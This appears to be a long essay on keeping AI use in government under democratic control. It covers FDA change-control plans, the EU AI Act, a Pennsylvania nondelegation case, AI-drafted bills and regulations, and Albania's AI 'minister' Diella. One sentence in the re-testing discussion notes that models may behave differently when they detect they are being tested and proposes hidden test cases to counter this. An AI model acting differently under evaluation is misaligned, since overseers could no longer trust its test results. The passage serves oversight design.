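The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed method for medical devices. When a company submits an AI device, it can include a "predetermined change control plan" that lists future updates and how the company will carry them out. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the listed updates without a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). It must follow the plan's steps for data, training, testing and deployment, and apply again for any update that isn't on the list or fails the plan's criteria. The FDA's final guidance also includes a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

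The FDA therefore approves a process and a set of tests together. For the fraud system, a plan might allow monthly retraining on new tribunal rulings, provided that each version stays within the ratio of harms parliament considers acceptable and treats migrants no worse than the version before. The plan could not allow changes to anything reserved for parliament, such as the ratio itself. It would also need the cumulative limit from the monthly example, because otherwise the ministry could follow every step and the system could still move far from what was approved.

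Medical devices are an easier case because doctors mostly agree on what a correct diagnosis is, whereas comparing two versions of a fraud system involves value judgements. A statute also allows the FDA to approve changes in advance. A ministry that created a plan for pre-approving changes to its own system would need to show that the Housing Support Act allowed it.

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. According to CERRE, a later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Whoever made the change, possibly the ministry, may take on the supplier's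 legal duties. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier described and assessed at the start don't count as substantial.

CERRE shows how hard it is to apply this test to ordinary changes. In the retailer example, it finds no clear answer for routine retraining, a lower cut-off or a new underlying model. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines. Suppliers also have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible, since the more they foresee, the less they have to reassess. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or advice to the series in which CERRE's paper appeared, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for it.)

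For the welfare system, the supplier would have to describe its monthly updates beforehand and show that they kept the system within the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The supplier normally carries out this assessment itself, so even a new assessment wouldn't mean that anyone accountable to voters had looked at the change. The Act's timetable could also discourage improvements. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new start date, but says it is unclear how this affects public authorities. Where this exemption applies, an operator can avoid the rules by leaving an old system as it is.

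### When a statute adopts the next edition

American courts have already considered what happens when a legislature approves something that a private body can later change. In 1996, the Pennsylvania legislature passed a law that let employers have a doctor rate an injured worker's impairment after about two years of benefits, using "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association (AMA). Workers rated at least 50% impaired could receive benefits for life, and others for at most 500 weeks. The guide was then in its fourth edition. The AMA published a fifth in 2001 and a sixth in 2008, and each took effect in Pennsylvania without a vote by the legislature.

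Mary Ann Protz, who had injured her knee at work, received a 10% rating under the sixth edition and challenged the law. The state's supreme court struck it down in 2017. In *Nondelegation in Pennsylvania* (2023), David Wecht, a justice of that court, and his law clerk, Lawrence McIntyre, explain that the legislature had let the AMA change the method whenever and however it wanted. The law contained no intelligible principle to guide the AMA and didn't require it to hold hearings, accept public comments or give reasons that a court could review.

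The legislature then passed a new law that named the sixth edition, second printing, April 2009. A trade union federation sued, but a lower court upheld the law. WorkCompWriter's *PA Court Says “Protz-Fix” is Constitutionally OK* (2019) reports that the court reasoned that a legislature may adopt existing standards as its own, because it then makes the policy choice itself. Doctors used the same edition under both laws, but legislators had now chosen it. The legislators also lowered the threshold from 50% to 35%. Many people think the sixth edition produces lower ratings than the fourth, so the vote gave legislators a chance to offset that.

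Other states' courts have been more lenient. WorkCompWriter's *The AMA is on Another Collision Course With Protz* (2020) describes a 1996 decision in which New Mexico's supreme court allowed future editions to apply automatically. The court thought it impractical to expect legislators to write medical standards, and feared that relying on an old edition would make ratings less accurate. Alaska has a compromise: within 90 days of a new edition, a state board must hold a public meeting to choose when doctors will start using it, though the board apparently can't reject the edition.

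By 2020, the AMA planned to update the sixth edition continuously instead of publishing a seventh. "The sixth edition" would then no longer identify one text, much as a product name doesn't identify one version of a language model. Pennsylvania's law refers to a particular printing, which fixes the text that legislators approved.

Under the Pennsylvania decision, a law requiring the welfare ministry to use "the supplier's latest model" would probably be invalid unless parliament added standards and safeguards. A law naming one dated version would be much more likely to be valid. New Mexico's court might accept either law. But legislators can read a medical guide before adopting it, or ask a doctor what effect it will have, whereas if they adopted a neural network "as their own," they would be relying mostly on its test results.

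A dispute about vaccines shows a further danger in approving a process. Nearly 600 American statutes and regulations refer to a federal advisory committee on immunization, according to ASTHO's *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law*. Congress never created the committee by statute, so it exists only under the health secretary's general power to appoint advisers. In January 2026, the health department cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. The process and methods differed from those of earlier revisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. In March, a federal judge suspended the new schedule, the committee's new appointments and all the new members' votes, and the government said it would appeal, according to KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on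 Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026).

State legislators who referred to the committee had probably assumed that it would keep working as it had. A ministry that approves a supplier's update process could make the same assumption, and the supplier could later dismiss its testers or be bought by another company. Approval of a process therefore needs to specify the features that made the process trustworthy, and to end if they disappear.

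### Expiry dates, version locks, re-testing and renewed votes

Parliament can use four devices to keep control of a changing system:

| Device | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Permission to use the system ends on a set day unless somebody renews it | Harm before that day |
| Version lock | Nobody may change the system without approval | Old errors, new kinds of cases and faults outside the model |
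| Re-testing | The ministry compares each new version with the approved one | Anything the tests don't measure |
| Renewed vote | Parliament decides again whether to use the system, and on what terms | Changes between votes |

An authorization with an expiry date lapses unless parliament renews it, so the system's supporters have to win a majority to keep it running. Otherwise, the system continues until a majority votes to stop it. An expiry date is well suited to systems that drift gradually or meet new kinds of cases, because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing the change.

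A **version lock** makes it clearest what somebody approved, and it suits a simple program that compares incomes with a legal limit. It works less well for a model the ministry rents, since suppliers retire old models and may alter the software around them. The lock also has to cover the instructions and the cut-off, because changing those can affect as many tenants as changing the model.

**Re-testing** is the only one of the four that can keep up with monthly updates. As with other measures of success, the supplier should not choose the tests. Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so the ministry should also mix unmarked claims with known answers into the ordinary work.

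A **renewed vote** is too slow to use for every update, but it is the only method that gives newly elected members a say. It is appropriate when a change affects one of the choices reserved for parliament, or when the total change from the approved version exceeds the set limit. For the fraud system, it would be sensible to lock the approved version, let the ministry replace it only after re-testing, and have permission expire every two years unless parliament votes to renew it.

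The expiry date gives parliament a real choice only if the ministry has kept enough caseworkers to pay tenants without the system. Otherwise, the minister will warn that 300,000 tenants may miss their rent unless parliament extends the system's permission, and members will have little choice but to agree.

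## Laws and regulations drafted by AI

An AI system may also have written the bill that parliament votes on when it decides whether to renew the fraud system's permission. The usual defence of this practice is that a text becomes law because the legislature votes for it, whoever wrote it. Unelected people already write bills. Lobbyists have long given finished bills to friendly members, and many parliaments employ lawyers, called parliamentary or legislative counsel, to turn members' ideas into legal language. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Ryan Calo says that 20-year-old interns write a lot of American legislation and that AI might improve on some of them.

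But suppose members voted to enact whatever was in a sealed envelope. The result might be legally valid, but members could not tell a tenant why they had chosen one of its rules, because they had voted without knowing what the rules were. The defence therefore depends on members knowing roughly what they are enacting, being able to amend it, and having some say in which options come before them.

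### A law about water meters

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used a 289-character instruction to have ChatGPT write a bill that would stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The bill included suggestions he had not asked for, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Rosário submitted it unchanged, without telling his 35 colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, The Independent reports. Several committees examined the bill, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, and the council passed it unanimously in October. The mayor approved it, and it took effect on November 23. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role six days later.

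The defence works well here because the bill dealt with one familiar problem and the committees had a chance to find its faults. But the bill is a weak test of the defence on harder subjects, because Rosário, according to To Vima, deliberately picked a boring subject so that the bill would pass.

Rosário also said that the bill would never have reached a vote if he had disclosed its origin. His colleagues might reasonably complain that hiding the author made the bill harder to scrutinise. A councillor who knows that the water company wrote a bill will look for clauses that favour the company, and one who knows that a chatbot wrote it will check whether the laws it cites exist. But the concealment doesn't invalidate the vote, since the councillors had the whole text and could judge it on its merits.

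The defence that a legislature's vote authorizes AI-drafted laws is much weaker in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the country's cabinet approved a new office that would use AI to help write laws, track the effects of existing ones and suggest amendments. The government expected lawmaking to become up to 70% faster. But the Federal National Council can only advise on bills. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its members, and a selected group of citizens elects the rest. Its vote therefore can't give a law democratic authorization, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

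### Choices inside the wording

Wade Ballou, who headed the drafting office of the US House of Representatives until 2024, expects AI to miss details such as whether a sum should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant (quoted in TaxProf Blog, *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity*, 2026). His example shows that choosing a technical term can be a significant policy decision.

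Suppose members of parliament want to give tenants "2,000 euros of tax relief." For a tenant taxed at 20%, a 2,000-euro deduction from her taxable income saves 400 euros. A credit, which comes off the tax itself, saves her the full 2,000 if she owes at least that much. A tenant too poor to owe income tax gets nothing from a deduction or an ordinary credit, but would get 2,000 euros from a grant. If a chatbot drafting the law writes "deduction" and nobody notices, the poorest tenants lose out even though no member decided they should.

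The U.S. Congress once had a procedure that made such choices explicit. Ward Hussey was the principal drafter of House tax bills for much of the postwar period. Members first discussed a tax proposal as a concept, without any text. Hussey then questioned their staff about the choices it involved and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the bill. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee began to require legislative language before its discussions. Staff who ask a chatbot for a bill skip the questioning, and TaxProf Blog suggests that this may be the end point of a long loss of expertise.

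Members usually amend the text in front of them, so a finished draft also narrows the options they consider, as the engineers' list of fraud settings did. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a group of conservative House Republicans proposed $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts with help from a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot." The tool generates text meant to comply with the Byrd Rule, which requires provisions passed by a simple majority under a special Senate procedure to affect the budget. If such a tool wrongly treated an idea as ineligible, members might drop the idea before anyone had argued for it.

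The reply is that lobbyists' drafts also set the agenda, and lobbyists don't volunteer versions that would cost their clients money, whereas a chatbot will write five versions on request. Monique Priestley, a state legislator in Vermont, told McQue that she used language models to compare how other states protect the data they hold. One comparison led her to a Californian law, and she introduced a bill based on it after asking a digital rights organization about it. The model influenced which law she looked at, but she chose it knowingly and with expert advice.

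This reply depends on how an office uses the tool. Before requesting a draft, an aide could ask the model to list the decisions the bill requires, much as Hussey did, and take the list to the member. An aide who asks only for a bill gets the model's default choices. Those choices could spread, since many offices use the same few products, and Calo points out that models trained on existing laws may make new ones more like past practice.

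### More text than anyone can read

In August 2026 the news site Politico reported that AI-written bills were swamping the House Office of Legislative Counsel, as summarized in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026). One anonymous person who had advised the office on technology said it spends more time fixing such bills than it would take to write them from scratch. This is the report's best-known claim, but nobody has published a measurement. Four congressional staffers confirmed that colleagues now routinely use AI for drafting. One Republican aide uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

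The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, according to Burke (2025) in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*. That is about 760 drafts for each of the 68 attorneys it had by the second year, or roughly three every two working days. The number of bills introduced in the House rose from 6,536 in 2015–16 to 10,564 in 2023–24. AI can't explain most of that increase, because about four fifths of it came before the 2023–24 Congress, the first to begin after ChatGPT's release. Congress also has fewer people to read these bills. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980.

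Even before chatbots, House members did not read everything they voted on. The House's defence bill for 2025 left committee at 1,008 pages, attracted more than 1,387 proposed amendments, and passed at 1,484 pages. At two minutes a page, the final version would take about 50 hours to read. Members relied on colleagues and staff who knew particular parts of it. Christiano thinks this kind of overlapping understanding can keep citizens in charge of experts.

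That arrangement needs at least one competent person to understand each part. Until recently that person was nearly always the drafter, since it is hard to write a clause without reading it. When AI generates the clause, there may be no such person. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* relays a complaint that staff now know their own bills less well. In 2025 the House office introduced a "formatting only" service for clients who want no legal review, to free its lawyers for other work. A member can therefore introduce a generated bill that no lawyer has read. A committee may still catch errors in the bill if it goes through one. Priestley worries about lobbyists who hand a generated amendment directly to a committee chair, although she knows of no case.

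AI can also help people read bills and amendments. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that the Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments and spot overlaps. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that flagged a mistake in gambling legislation. The mistake had let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister then encouraged parliament to check bills with AI.

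AI summaries of bills are a less reliable aid. The Congressional Research Service tested AI on its backlog of bill summaries and found that under 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Those standards may be strict, and the service was asking for $1.6 million for staff and a specialized model, so improved tools might do much better. But a member who relies on a bad summary may vote for a bill she has misunderstood. An AI tool that finds errors is safer because a person can look up each clause it flags. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a missed mistake leaves parliament no worse off than before, unless people have stopped checking for themselves.

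### Whose intention a court looks for

When a statute is unclear, judges sometimes ask what the legislature meant. If a language model chose the words, there may be no author whose purpose they can recover. Engadget mentions AI-generated bills that define "state" without including the District of Columbia and tribal nations. A court could hardly learn from the model whether that exclusion was deliberate.

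Courts have never really looked for the drafter's intention. A lobbyist may have inserted a clause hoping to exempt her client, but the client is exempt only if its wording provides for the exemption. Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* that a large assembly of people with different views has no shared intention beyond the text it voted on. Judges who take this approach give little weight to who wrote the text and read it as an informed reader would.

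The problem is more serious for judges who look at debates and committee reports. In American tax law, expert staff used to write reports to accompany bills, and members relied on those reports to decide how to vote. Judges could also rely on an AI-generated report if members had read it, because it would show what they thought they were passing. If nobody had read it, a judge who cited it would be attributing to the legislature a purpose that no legislator had.

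The judge then has to settle the question, so a court makes a choice that belonged to parliament. Careless human drafting has the same effect (the exemption for casinos in Estonia was presumably unintended), so AI adds to an old problem. Legislators could reduce this problem by having the sponsor sign a short statement of the choices in the bill and answer questions about it before the vote.

### Regulations need the agency's own reasons

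A member of parliament may vote for the Housing Support Act because she cares about tenants, because her party told her to, or because she wants the session to end. The Act binds people whatever her reason, and she answers for it at the next election. Unelected agency officials issue regulations without such a vote. They have only the power that a statute gives them, within any limits the constitution sets on delegation.

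American law therefore requires more of agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must generally publish its proposal, invite public comments, respond to them, and justify the final rule in detail. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

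In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write its regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. Staff would check the drafts first, and one employee thought the job would amount to proofreading. By then the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

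The plan's progress was less clear. In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. The department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim that it was leading a wider federal effort.

The explanation that accompanies a rule is part of what justifies an unelected body in making rules, though the presenter reportedly dismissed much of it as "word salad." Suppose the welfare ministry proposes a regulation under which a score above 80 counts as reasonable grounds for suspending a payment. A tenants' group comments that seasonal workers score highly only because their income is irregular. An official who has to answer this comment will look at the data, and she may find that the group is right and persuade the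 ministry to change the rule. If the ministry instead has a language model write the answer and no official looks at the data, the ministry will still publish a statement that it considered the objection, although nobody did. A court that reviews the answer will then be testing an argument that had no part in the decision.

Officials have always been able to decide first and find reasons later, often with junior staff writing the reasons, which is a fair objection to treating generated text as uniquely dishonest. An official who checks a generated argument, finds it sound and adopts it has given a reason as good as any other. But a junior lawyer who can't make the argument work may tell her boss, whereas a model usually produces the argument anyway, and someone else has to notice that it fails.

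Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that to meet its legal duties, an agency must confirm for itself that a model's reasoning is complete and reliable, not merely proofread the output. Ascher, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, admits that no court has tested this argument. If courts accept it, they will expect more than a signature, as with sign-off in individual cases, and verifying a draft may take up most of the time saved by having AI write it.

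Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but it is generally impossible to trace how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Opponents could raise this objection to any AI-generated rule, even one with no visible mistakes. Errors add a more ordinary risk, since opponents can also challenge a rule whose justification cites an invented study. If a court strikes a rule down, the agency has to start again, which delays the policy for the voters who wanted it.

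Zerzan also said that the department was "flooding the zone." Lawsuits protect the public only from rules that somebody challenges. If an agency issued 100 badly reasoned rules and its opponents could afford to contest only 10, the other 90 would stay in force.

### Sorting the public's comments

Agencies and ministries also use AI to analyze the comments they receive. In 2025 the British government used Consult, a tool built by its own staff, to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes. The government said that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. It claims that such tools could save 75,000 days of manual work a year.

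Twenty-two hours spread over 50,000 responses is 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can't have read them all. At a minute each, they could have read about 1,300, or under 3%. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate how often the tool puts a response under the wrong theme, but it will probably miss a single unusual response.

One letter can matter a great deal, because a consultation isn't a vote. Suppose 30,000 people write that water bills are too high, and one engineer writes that a proposed pressure standard would burst pipes laid before 1950. A tool that groups comments by theme may file her letter under "infrastructure concerns." The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each commenter as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. Such a tool would record the engineer as one more opponent. An agency that has to respond to her argument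 needs a tool that also flags unusual comments, and an official who reads them in full.

AI makes comments easier to write as well as to sort. Britain already has a tool that helps people object to planning applications. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an obvious way to stop a flood of comments is to limit each citizen to one. That would help officials who treat the number of comments as a measure of opinion. Officials who look only for arguments would count 10,000 copies of one argument once, and the copies would do harm mainly by hiding other arguments.

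Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the British parliament, wants governments to declare when and how they use such tools. A ministry could also publish the list of themes with the responses filed under each. The engineer could then look up her letter, see that the tool had misfiled it, and complain before the rule took effect.

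## AI systems named to public office

In the cases so far, AI systems scored claims, chose settings or wrote drafts, while people held the offices. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had been a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. MercoPress (2025) reported that Rama promised Diella would manage and award all public contracts and make tenders "100% free of corruption."

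The promise addressed a real problem with corruption among officials. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites a count of 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases.

### What the decrees did

A presidential decree of September 12 appointed Rama as prime minister, and another of September 15 appointed his cabinet. Both made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members on the official list.

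The government's website, however, calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence," according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. On September 18, Diella appeared on two large screens in parliament as a woman in traditional Albanian dress and spoke for three minutes. According to the speech, the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" but of duties and accountability, Semini (2025) reports in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. Opposition members banged on their tables until parliament's speaker cut the debate short. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

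The members who cast those 82 votes were approving the programme of a cabinet that formally didn't include Diella. A vote on a whole programme also settles little about what one system may decide, so the votes would only weakly support a claim that Diella has democratic authorization.

### What Diella has done in procurement

By September 2025, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions on the portal, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the government's website. This service doesn't involve choosing between bidders. In February 2026, the IT expert Besmir Semanaj said there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

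At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had raised no objection, and the state was now ready to start building an AI-powered procurement system. He had earlier expected such a system to be fully operational by the end of 2026, according to Tirfax News.

He also said that ministers no longer had any connection with tenders. He credited this to the Central Purchasing Operator, a specialized public body that now runs tenders for the ministries. Responsibility for contracts had therefore passed from ministers to other officials.

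The planned system would also collect companies' documents from over 40 public registers, draft the specifications, calculate the maximum price, and review and evaluate the offers. Anyone with an objection could have the process checked by hand. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reports that Rama promised the final decision would always stay with the relevant committees.

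The strength of that assurance depends on what the committees still have to decide. Suppose two companies bid to build a road. Company A asks for 9 million euros and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, while company B asks for 9.9 million and scores 95. The lowest bid gets 100 points for price, and a higher bid gets proportionally fewer, so B gets 90.9. If price counts for 80% of the total and quality for the rest, A wins by 94 points to 91.7. If price counts for 70%, B wins by 92.1 to 91. The choice of weight therefore decides who gets the contract, but a committee that sees only the totals would probably confirm either winner.

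A dishonest company would then want to influence whoever sets the weights. Brojka also warns that a system trained on tenders with hidden corruption would keep favouring the same bidders and make the results look legitimate. Shehu reports that in December 2025 a court ordered measures including house arrest against some senior officials at the agency that runs Diella, during an investigation into alleged corruption that reportedly involved tenders for digital services. The allegations illustrate why removing ministers from tenders might not be enough to prevent corruption, though they aren't evidence that anyone tampered with Diella.

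### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister responsibilities found in neither the constitution nor the law. The court rejected their request on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons on November 9.

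The majority never decided whether the deputies were right. Radio Nacional (2026) describes three ways in which the case might have gone ahead, and why each failed:

- The court can review general rules in the abstract, but these provisions concerned one person, Rama, and created no new powers or structures by themselves.
- It can settle disputes over which institution holds a power, but the deputies had not shown that anyone had infringed a power of their own.
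- It can check whether someone is eligible for office, but the majority found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet or to any other constitutional office.

The majority described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. The rules on who may become a minister therefore didn't apply to it. The majority also called it an instrument for processing procurement data, though Rama had said earlier that year that the procurement system had yet to be built.

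The majority then said, in general remarks about AI in government, that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. It added that using such a tool requires a clear legal basis and human oversight, and that officials must be able to suspend a system if somebody may have manipulated its data. It also said that responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power.

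The decrees remain in force, but the court's majority found no appointment in them and did not rule on whether they were constitutional. Some press accounts made the ruling sound like a victory for Diella. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) concluded that the appointment remains in force. According to the headline of *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), an otherwise detailed report, the court held that the prime minister has the power to create the platform, but the article itself doesn't support this. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* correctly reported in October that the decision had not confirmed the appointment's constitutionality.

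Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). In their view, a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that calling Diella a minister conflicts with the law on how the cabinet and the administration are organized, so they didn't accept that the title was just a matter of image.

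Under the majority's reasoning, an appointee's complete unfitness for office can, oddly, protect a decree from review under the eligibility rules. If a decree made the prime minister responsible for the functioning of a "ministerial horse," those rules wouldn't apply, because the horse would have no legal capacity either. The majority could fairly answer, as a matter of law, that such a decree gives the horse no power, so there is nothing to review. But a company that loses a tender and hears that "minister Diella" ranked the bids may not know which official to complain about, and the dissenters took that kind of confusion more seriously than the majority did.

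The majority's remarks help this company, since they leave an official responsible. However, the court didn't need those remarks to dismiss the case, so it isn't clear how much weight later courts will give them. One judge who agreed with the result thought the majority had also taken up questions the deputies hadn't raised. He warned that this might stop people from bringing those questions to the court.

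### What an office-holder has to be able to do

A parliament could give an AI system legal personality, as parliaments have done for companies, which also lack bodies. This would remove one of the majority's reasons but not the dissenters' objection. A minister's political responsibility involves answering questions, giving reasons, resigning when something goes badly wrong, and facing punishment or removal.

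Albania's deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, is a human case for comparison. The anti-corruption court suspended her over accusations of abuse of office and corruption, and prosecutors asked parliament to lift her immunity so that they could arrest her. The governing majority put off considering the request for more than six weeks, and Rama insisted that she was not accused of corruption, according to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026). By the time parliament approved her dismissal, she was a defendant, accused of violating the equal treatment of bidders in public tenders, as Mesazhi's *Kuvendi i Shqipërisë miraton ndryshimet në kabinetin qeveritar* reports. The accusations may be unfounded, and the process was slow and partisan, but it could work only because she could lose her post and her liberty.

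Diella comes closest to doing a minister's job when it answers questions, which a chatbot can do at any hour. But a minister is also bound by her answers, and members of parliament can hold it against her if she misleads them. If Diella gave a false answer, they would have to turn to whoever runs it.

**Giving reasons** is harder, since a system's explanation of a decision may not be the real reason for it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* explains that people who can't understand how a system works can't effectively challenge its decisions or obtain redress.

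An official who resigns gives something up to accept blame or to protest. An AI system could produce a resignation letter, but its operator could restart it. Punishment has the same problem, because the system has nothing to lose.

Somebody can switch off an AI system named to public office, but it may be unclear who has the right to do so. The Albanian parliament votes on decrees that dismiss ministers, but it cannot dismiss Diella this way because Diella holds no appointment. Members who wanted to remove Diella would have to persuade Prime Minister Edi Rama, pass a law against the system, or bring down his government.

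Like AI systems, some human office-holders can't be held personally accountable for their official acts. Courts usually can't prosecute a constitutional monarch, and she doesn't have to explain to parliament why she signed a law. Constitutions allow this because ministers answer for what she signs. An AI system could hold an office on the same terms if a named official approved and answered for every contract. But the official would then hold the power, and the system's title would mainly confuse people about who had made the decisions.

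### Can a machine rule illegitimately?

The missing capacities can be used to defend rule by AI as well as to argue against it. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) responds to the philosopher John Danaher's argument about "algocracy," or rule by algorithms, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. On Volkov's reading, Danaher thinks such rule is illegitimate because people can't see how the algorithms reach their decisions.

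Volkov replies that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads rulers to violate their obligations to the public. If a minister rejects a company's bid and won't explain why, she wrongs the company because she owes it an explanation. An algorithm doesn't seem to have obligations of this kind, so the usual standards of legitimacy don't apply to it quite as strongly. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate, not that it is legitimate.

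One response is to place the obligations on the people who use the system. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make decisions with automated systems owe a duty of consideration to those affected, and that using an opaque system can violate it. Albanian officials who relied on a ranking they couldn't understand might therefore wrong a bidder even if the system had no duties. This argument works well when officials still use the system to decide. If the system decided alone, the duty would have to fall on the people who handed over the decision and could still take it back.

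Another response is that power can be illegitimate without anybody violating a duty. Suppose a cleaner at a ministry finds a road contract on a desk and signs it, believing she is allowed to. She may have chosen the best bidder and wronged no one, but the contract has no authority because she had no power to award it. The main question in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* is of this kind, since it is about why those in control of a system are entitled to decide. Volkov's argument doesn't seem to address that question, because it concerns how rulers must treat people and not who made them rulers.

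Volkov's premise may even support the dissenting judges. A minister's office consists of duties as well as powers, such as telling parliament the truth and treating bidders equally. If a system can't owe anybody anything, it can't take on those duties and so can't hold the office, although it might still determine who gets a contract.

### An adviser and a candidate

Governments and candidates have also tried giving AI systems more modest roles. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, presented an AI system called Ion as an honorary adviser to his government. It was supposed to collect people's opinions, partly from social media, and summarize them for ministers. An adviser needs few of an office-holder's capacities, because the ministers it advises still make the decisions and answer to parliament. The risk was that ministers would treat a summary of online opinion as the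 voters' decision.

In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with an AI avatar called AI Steve. Voters could talk to the avatar, and Endacott promised to vote in parliament according to the views gathered through it. He won 179 votes. If he had won, Endacott himself would have been the member of parliament. He could have broken his promise, and he would have been answerable for his votes either way. In one respect, his candidacy had a better claim to democratic authorization than Diella did, because he put the arrangement to the voters and they could reject it. But they would have had no say in how the software summarized their views.

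### A title without power, and power without a title

Diella's appointment, if it was one, appears to have been nominal so far. Committees and the Central Purchasing Operator decide on contracts, and Rama is responsible for the system. A nominal appointment leaves the chain of delegation intact as long as the people who actually decide have legal power to do so. But it weakens the chain of accountability, because a government can blame an unpopular contract on an avatar. The court's remarks rule out that excuse in law, but voters may still believe it.

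A real transfer of power could happen without an announcement. Suppose the new procurement system sets the weights and ranks the offers, and the committees approve the top-ranked offer every time. The committees would no longer be using their legal power to choose, so the chain of delegation would break between the committee and the contract. Under the court's principle that a tool can't transfer a power, the committees would remain legally responsible for choices they didn't really make, but the principle wouldn't prevent the transfer in practice.

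Parliament could instead pass a law that makes the system's ranking binding, fixes the weights, and expires unless parliament renews it. Voters would then authorize the decision indirectly, through a choice their representatives knowingly made. Accountability would be the weak point, so the law would also have to name an official who can stop an award and answers for the results. The Albanian court hasn't decided whether the constitution would allow such a law.

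A system's title is poor evidence of its power. A system called a "minister" may decide nothing, while an untitled program in a purchasing office may decide every contract. Better evidence would be how often the committees depart from the program's ranking and who can change the weights that produce it.
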